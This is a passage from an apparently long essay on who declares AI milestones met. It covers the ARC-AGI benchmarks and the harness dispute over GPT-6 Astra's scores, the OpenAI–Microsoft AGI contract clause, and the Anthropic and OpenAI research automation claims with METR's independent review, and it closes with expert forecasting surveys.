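When Chollet presented o3's result in December 2024, he said that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI" (quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The paper adds that the tasks have a very specific structure, in which each task has a single correct solution and the test-taker must find the simplest rule. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general."

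**ARC-AGI-2** followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and the average task takes a person about 300 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model that had practised on artificially generated puzzles. (Competitors had limited computing power, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of large commercial models.)

ARC Prize suspects that large models' high scores on both versions partly reflect overfitting, in which a model learns features of the test instead of the general skill. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. As evidence, the paper describes a run in which Gemini 3 called the number 3 green, which is correct in ARC's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.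 This shows that the model had learned a lot about ARC puzzles, but not how much that raised its score.

All three responses apply to ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize accepts that rising scores reflected a real advance in reasoning, but it also thinks familiarity with the puzzles inflated the scores, and it has replaced the test.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. To rule out lucky passes, the designers checked that programs pressing buttons at random for up to a million steps couldn't beat any level after the introductory one. They also tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video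 games.

The score depends on how many moves the system needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The score can't exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is misleading when it says, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people could solve every game, while the 0.26% also reflects the penalty for extra moves. A player who needed 14 moves where the baseline was 10 would score only 51%. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the gap between people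 and machines in March was still enormous, but about half as large as the announcement implied.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | System |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.37% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| July | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| September | 62.7% or 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |

### The dispute over 62.7% and 99.9%

The two September scores come from different harnesses, and the argument over which harness to use began before Astra. ARC Prize originally tested every model with the same simple software and no special features, to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built tools for it. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

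In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was distorting the results. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

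The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted the argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison is unsound because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games and the 30.2% for Opus 5 came from a semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness.

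When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize published results for both kinds of harness. With the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
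| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline here was the median among people who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten.

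OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many outlets compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did the same, and points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%.

But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, and that was on the public games. Astra did far better than its predecessor with either kind of harness, so the model must account for much of the improvement.

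The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, because they all work through the same interface. The adapter score is better for finding out whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness anyway. That is reasonable, but it requires the model to write good notes for itself, which the human testers never had to do. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

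With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for Astra. With the Standard harness it isn't, and it can still distinguish between models.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The organization said the games are limited because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI yet. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had advocated for years, but wanted to know how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

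TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI also changed five metrics in its announcement after publishing it, and that a rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. An early draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That matches the maximum-effort run in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI probably switched to the high-effort run because it scored better. The difference hardly matters for ARC-AGI-3, where every adapter run scored above 96%.

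The dispute was still unresolved at the end of October. On 28 October the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI hadn't reported a result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so neither ARC-AGI-3 score shows whether Astra meets that definition.

### When is it moving the goalposts?

People who think AI has come further than critics admit can point out that machines mastered chess, passed the Turing test and saturated ARC-AGI-1, and that critics asked for something else each time. If no result could ever persuade these critics, they weren't using the milestones as real tests.

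The usual reply is that a pass can reveal that a criterion was poor. Nobody knew in 1950 that a machine could chat convincingly and still lack many other human abilities. Researchers learned this by building such machines, and it would be odd to keep a criterion after learning that it doesn't work. A doctor who discovers that healthy people often test positive for a disease should change the test, even if someone who has just received a result objects.

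Both sides can be right about different cases. The charge is probably fair if the people who proposed the criterion didn't write down beforehand what a pass would mean and the revision doesn't name the ability that is still missing.

| Revision | Meaning written beforehand? | Missing ability named? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the Turing test as a sign of general intelligence | No, people disagreed about it for decades | Partly, since critics say that it measures humanlikeness but disagree about what to test instead |
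| Replacing ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2 | Partly, but Chollet's "acid test" caveat came with o3's high score | Yes, combining several rules |
| Replacing ARC-AGI-2 with ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, as one step in a series | Yes, exploring and finding the goal without instructions |
| Declining to call Astra AGI | Mostly | Yes, but only in general terms |

Correcting a faulty test, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, keeps the ability under test the same, so it doesn't move the goalposts. The switch to ARC-AGI-3 is also easy to defend because of its timing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025, when machines were still far from mastering ARC-AGI-2.

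The Astra case is less clear. ARC Prize says it said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't be proof of AGI. But it also wrote on its benchmark page that people could declare the arrival of AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented data from 458 people with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could fairly have concluded that matching human performance on these games would mean AGI had arrived.

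The statements are consistent. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that learns simple games far more slowly than people do fails that definition, but one that learns them quickly might still be slow to learn other skills, such as plumbing. So the low scores in April were good evidence that AGI hadn't arrived, but the high scores in September didn't prove its arrival. ARC Prize would have avoided some of the confusion by saying this as prominently as it advertised the gap.

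Anyone who sets a criterion should say what a pass would show. A caveat written beforehand, such as "a pass won't prove AGI", isn't enough by itself, because it can be attached to any test. ARC Prize did this reasonably well in its paper, which defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency in games the system has never seen.

If new tests keep replacing old ones, the series also needs a stopping point. In his 2024 post about o3, Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By that standard, critics who say a system still lacks something should be able to produce a task that most people can do and the system can't.

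ARC Prize's current plans don't clearly meet that standard. It is considering how future benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Most people have never invented anything important, and very few could improve an AI model. A benchmark for these abilities could be valuable, but a system that failed it might still match ordinary people at everything they can do.

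## Who may declare a milestone met

When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI, Nvidia's chief executive and ARC Prize gave different verdicts on what it had achieved, and nobody had agreed beforehand whose verdict would count.

Ideally, whoever declares a milestone met can see all the evidence and has nothing to gain from the answer. Such people are hard to find, because those with the best access usually work for the developer or depend on it. The laundry company's engineers know about every shirt the robot scorched, including those in unreported trials, but they benefit if the robot sells. A customer has no reason to overstate the robot's abilities, but she only sees how it handles her own clothes.

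| Possible declarer | Evidence it can see | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Almost everything, including unreleased models and failed runs | Usually wants a pass, but may want a delay if a pass brings new duties |
| A contract partner | Whatever the contract entitles it to see | Often gains from the answer that costs the developer money |
| The keeper of the test | Results on its own test, but little about how the developer trained the model | Wants people to keep using its test |
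| An appointed panel | Whatever the parties hand over | Depends on who picks and pays the members |
| An outside auditor | Internal records, if the developer agrees | Fairly small if it takes no payment, though it may want to be invited back |

OpenAI and Microsoft had to choose among these for AGI itself, because their contract attached large sums of money to it.

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2024

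When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). That limit fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, since investors could profit from earlier products without owning rights to AGI.

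The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had achieved it. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the clause as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could pull. OpenAI could therefore free itself from the contract by deciding that it had achieved AGI.

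The companies apparently tried to make the trigger more concrete. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. According to that report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure made sense as protection for investors, who wouldn't lose their rights before OpenAI could pay them in full, but it was a poor test of general intelligence. A company might earn that much from a narrow system that places advertisements, while a system that could do any job might never earn it if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The word "ability" was also open to dispute, because someone would have to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it.

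### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration. The panel could therefore reject a premature claim, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to start a review if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

Microsoft stood to lose several benefits after a declaration. Until AGI, it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service. It had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The two companies would also keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and the announcement set no end date for this.

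Microsoft's licence to models and products, however, would last through 2032 and now included models built after AGI. The companies had therefore already dropped the original limit to pre-AGI technology. The panel's decision would mainly affect money, exclusivity and access to research.

OpenAI would generally have gained from an early declaration. If it owed Microsoft a net $10 billion a year under the revenue agreement, for example, it would pay Microsoft another $10 billion for each year that passed without a verified declaration. Microsoft had one reason to want an early declaration too, because if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, it had to respect limits on computing power until AGI was declared. But those limits were far above the size of the systems that companies were using to train leading models, so Microsoft probably still preferred a late date.

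A panel can settle a conflict like this if both sides trust its members and know what rule they will apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. TechRadar also wondered who would choose the members, but it went too far in writing that the deal had turned AGI into "a formal, technical milestone", since the companies hadn't published the rule the panel would apply.

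They still hadn't done so four months later, on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners. That day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people about their existing contract. "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," OpenAI (2026) wrote, and Microsoft posted the same words on its own blog. The companies thus confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but they didn't quote it. The 2019 definition in the court exhibit may not have been the one the panel would have used, since by then the companies had reportedly added the profit test and renegotiated the deal.

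### What the companies removed in April 2026

The companies announced another agreement on 27 April 2026. Compared with the October announcement, its terms were:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
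| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Sharing of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft pays nothing |
| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Access for software developers only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud service |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says so directly, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI.

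The companies' statements show that AGI no longer affects the payments and that Microsoft's exclusive rights ended without AGI being declared. But the April announcement doesn't include the term AGI, and the companies didn't say what had happened to the panel or to the rule about research methods. The panel is probably gone, because it would have little left to decide. The companies didn't name a panel member or publish a criterion in any of the three announcements, so outsiders never learned how the panel would have worked.

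OpenAI and Microsoft said they wanted certainty and greater predictability. According to The Decoder, citing The Information, they began renegotiating because OpenAI planned to offer its products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft worried that this would violate the Azure contract. No public dispute over whether a model was AGI forced the change.

Still, a calendar date suited both companies better than a test of capability, because it doesn't depend on either company's actions or on experts' judgment. Exame reports that the new terms also help OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Investors can estimate the cost of a capped payment through 2030 much more easily than that of a payment that ends when an unnamed panel decides an unpublished definition has been met.

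The disadvantage is that the date doesn't depend on what AI can do. If OpenAI built AGI in 2027, it would still owe Microsoft money until the end of 2030 or until it reached the cap. A fixed date is fine for dividing revenue, but it would be a bad way to time a safety rule, because a dangerous system might arrive years before the rule took effect.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI can announce that it has reached its own goals without anyone else's agreement. In October 2025, Altman set two targets for the company: by September 2026 it would have an AI that could assist with research as an intern does, and by March 2028 one that could do more of a researcher's job. On 6 September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had met the first target.

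OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no required success rate, and it doesn't limit how much a person may help.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, apparently because agents were answering their questions.

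These figures are good evidence that researchers find the agents useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends three days on a dead end adds three days to the total.

OpenAI's data on success are more relevant to the milestone. The company used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

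This doesn't contradict the claim, since the definition allows human direction and real interns need help too. But "direction" could mean setting the task and checking the result, or getting the agent unstuck every hour. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably need even more on tasks lasting a few days, which the definition includes.

The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 60 as successes, 20 as failures and 20 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. An outsider would need to know how many cases were uncertain and have people check a sample of those labeled as successes or failures.

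Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted the problem that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Willison (2026) suspected that recursive self-improvement, the larger goal the intern is supposed to serve, was OpenAI's "new AGI".

The announcement was more than advertising. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, explained some of its methods and wrote that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with these numbers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If OpenAI expects regulators to read its claims, it has some reason not to exaggerate them.

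The claim is plausible, since OpenAI probably does have a system that can complete some well-defined research tasks with help. But the same loose definition might have let it announce success several months earlier or later. The next milestone is defined even less clearly. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki plan to "define what that means" when they reach the automated researcher in 2028. OpenAI could make that claim much more informative by publishing a success rate, a task length and a limit on human help beforehand.

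### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic avoided the need for a pass mark by publishing a percentage. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its Claude models. The estimate uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which is explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no human takes part.

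In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Claude as collaborating on about 90% of the staff's work. That figure includes the 26% that Claude leads.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI work is risky and that no standard method exists.

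Even a modest bias in the ratings could matter. If Claude actually led 15% of the work, and the rating model misclassified 13% of the rest as AL4, the index would be 26%.

The February figure is some evidence against an error that large. If the model had wrongly promoted 13% of ordinary work in February, the index would have shown at least 13%, but Anthropic found less than 1%. This argument only works if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Borderline cases were also probably rarer in February, when Claude did less. So there is good reason to believe that Claude's share rose a lot, but the exact figure of 26% is less certain.

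Some readers have already relied heavily on the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads. It seems likely to be harder, since people usually delegate the easiest tasks first.

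Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, which gives the index an advantage over a single announcement like OpenAI's. A company can choose when to announce that it has built a research intern, but if it has promised regular figures, people will notice when one is missing. They will also notice if the figure falls, unless Anthropic changes the method without saying so.

### What an outside check found

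From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR study how much faster its models were improving and how much of that speedup was due to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

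Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR could include newer models that the public couldn't see. Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, guessing that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The researchers treated these guesses as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the speed of a whole company.

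METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer that certifies its own milestones can therefore understate its progress as well as overstate it, and readers can't tell which from the public version alone.

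Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would increase the danger by helping other companies go faster.

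That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the public then has to trust METR. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models, as it acknowledges in *Featured Research*. An evaluator might hesitate to annoy companies it depends on in this way. It is reassuring that METR published a finding as awkward as the one about the risk report.

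The assessment also raised the question of who may declare that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a milestone, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against the policy. Cotra can give her opinion, but Anthropic wrote the policy and makes the official judgement. Its incentives are the reverse of OpenAI's under the AGI clause, because a company may prefer not to reach a threshold that brings extra precautions.

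### What independent verification would take

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes several indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. This figure would come from a company's accounts, so it wouldn't depend on an AI model's ratings.

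To verify the 26%, an outsider could start by drawing a random sample of the work records. Anthropic should not draw the sample itself, because it could leave out embarrassing cases. Human raters from outside the company would classify each record without seeing Claude's rating. With 400 independent records, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The raters could publish the percentage and how often they disagreed with Claude, while keeping every record confidential. Anthropic might still object to showing them the records, but it has already let METR see material that is at least as sensitive.

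The research intern would be harder to verify, because the auditor would first need a stricter definition. OpenAI and the auditor could agree on a set of new research tasks that take a person three days, the required success rate, and what a supervisor may do beyond setting the task. The auditor would also need the records of failed and uncertain attempts, and the right to publish a negative verdict. If the evidence had to stay secret, a second organization could examine the same records and say whether it agreed with the auditor.

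Outside review has already led to corrections. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Readers could compare the two to see what had changed.

Anthropic's newer commitment goes further, with plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and "monitor key metrics" such as those Anthropic published in September. These metrics include the automation index, by name or nearly so, but monitoring it could mean anything from reading the number each month to rating the records again. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this programme, so that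 assessment doesn't show how the programme will work.

OpenAI has arranged less outside review for its research intern claim. It didn't offer the claim to an outside judge in its September announcement, though it plans to keep publishing its own figures and argues that companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. Altman has since pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September provides for external auditors. It is unclear whether either promise covers claims about milestones.

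All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Thezvi endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full METR report whether or not the company agreed. Legislators would still need someone who could interpret the evidence, and METR's own researchers were unsure what much of it meant.

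## How expert communities judge the criteria

Experts with full access to an AI company might still disagree about whether it had built AGI. When OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an expert panel would verify a claim to have built AGI, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the problem of how the panel's members would decide.

Suppose the laundry robot succeeds in 17 homes and leaves the towels slightly damp in an eighteenth. Two roboticists might disagree about whether those towels count as dry, and so about whether the robot met its criterion. They might also agree that it failed but disagree about whether the criterion was a good one, because one of them thinks 15 homes out of 20 would have been plenty. Roboticists have no special authority on how good the criterion is, because families know better how many failures they would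 put up with.

In surveys, AI experts are rarely asked how to judge a milestone list or what makes one meaningful. They are usually asked to predict when a milestone will be reached, and their answers also depend on how strictly each of them interprets the criterion.

### Similar questions, dates 69 years apart

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the organizers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

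The respondents gave full automation a 50% chance only after 122 years, much later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two sound almost the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

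The same thing happened in later editions. The 2022 edition had answers from 738 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports answers to the 2023 edition from 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues.

| Edition | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
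| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the two editions, which attracted a lot of attention. In 2023, the choice of question shifted the date by more than five times as much.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so the gap probably doesn't come from different kinds of people answering them. More likely, the wording made people think of different things. "Every occupation" brings to mind particular surgeons and teachers, while "every task" is abstract and perhaps easier to imagine a machine doing. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although the questions were about what machines could do.

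Changing the threshold can also have a large effect on forecasts. Gruetzemacher and two colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the forecast time.

But a looser criterion doesn't always produce an earlier forecast. Another team's 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (not the research agenda of the same name mentioned earlier), asked when machines would be able to do "almost all" economically relevant tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060, while the 2016 respondents, who were asked the stricter question about every task, had said 2058. It's hard to predict which changes of wording will matter.

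The 2023 respondents answered that autumn, when there were not yet models that reason at length before responding, so their dates reflect what researchers believed then. Their answers about narrower achievements are easier to check. They saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to do several specific tasks, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model. Someone can test a system on these tasks in 2028 to see whether the researchers were too cautious.

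### AGI by majority vote

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, avoids some of these problems by letting a panel decide. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. FRI also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record.

In the survey of April and May 2026, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that:

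- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The definition compares AI with how well people worked in 2025. This addresses Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that human work keeps changing, because the standard stays the same even if accountants later hand most of their tasks to machines. But the word "every" makes the definition very demanding, since a system that could do the work of lawyers, programmers and economists would still fail if it were a mediocre psychotherapist.

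The median expert gave an 80% chance that the majority would agree by 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People could easily misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is about 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. (This is approximate, since the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

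A vote has advantages over a fixed test. Panellists can consider any evidence, including results from tests that nobody has invented yet. Developers can train a model for an exam, but it's harder to fool hundreds of people who can try the model on their own work. A vote also doesn't have to wait for someone to organize a particular test, a requirement that may keep Metaculus' question about weakly general AI open longer than it should be.

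The disadvantage is that panellists are predicting their own panel's judgement. A panellist who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035, but thinks her colleagues won't admit it until 2045, should answer 2045. The written definition limits this circularity by giving them something specific to agree on. If they ignore it and vote according to their own ideas of AGI, the result will partly measure how people's use of the term has changed.

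The result also depends on who is on the panel. Imagine that 70% of industry members and 40% of academics think AGI exists. A panel with 40 industry members and 60 academics would have 52 votes in favour, so it would conclude that AGI exists. A panel with 30 industry members and 70 academics would have only 49 and would conclude that it doesn't, even though neither group had changed its opinion. FRI could reduce this problem by publishing each group's vote along with the total.

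FRI also asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon, and the forecasts were soon out of date. The time horizon is the length of software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. For the longest horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

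On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. For the median expert's forecast to be right, the record could rise by only 18 more minutes in almost eight months. This is good evidence that the panel had underestimated progress on the benchmark, but weaker evidence that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, because the benchmark covers software, while FRI's definition also covers jobs such as teaching and negotiating.

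Adding more experts might not help much. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from each expert's uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. With a thousand more experts, FRI could calculate the median more precisely, but the experts would be as unsure and divided as before.

### Whether AGI is a good goal

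The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) came closer to asking whether AGI is worth aiming for. Its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers who examined 17 topics between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel also ran a survey, which 475 people answered. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about 67% of them worked in academia and 19% at companies.

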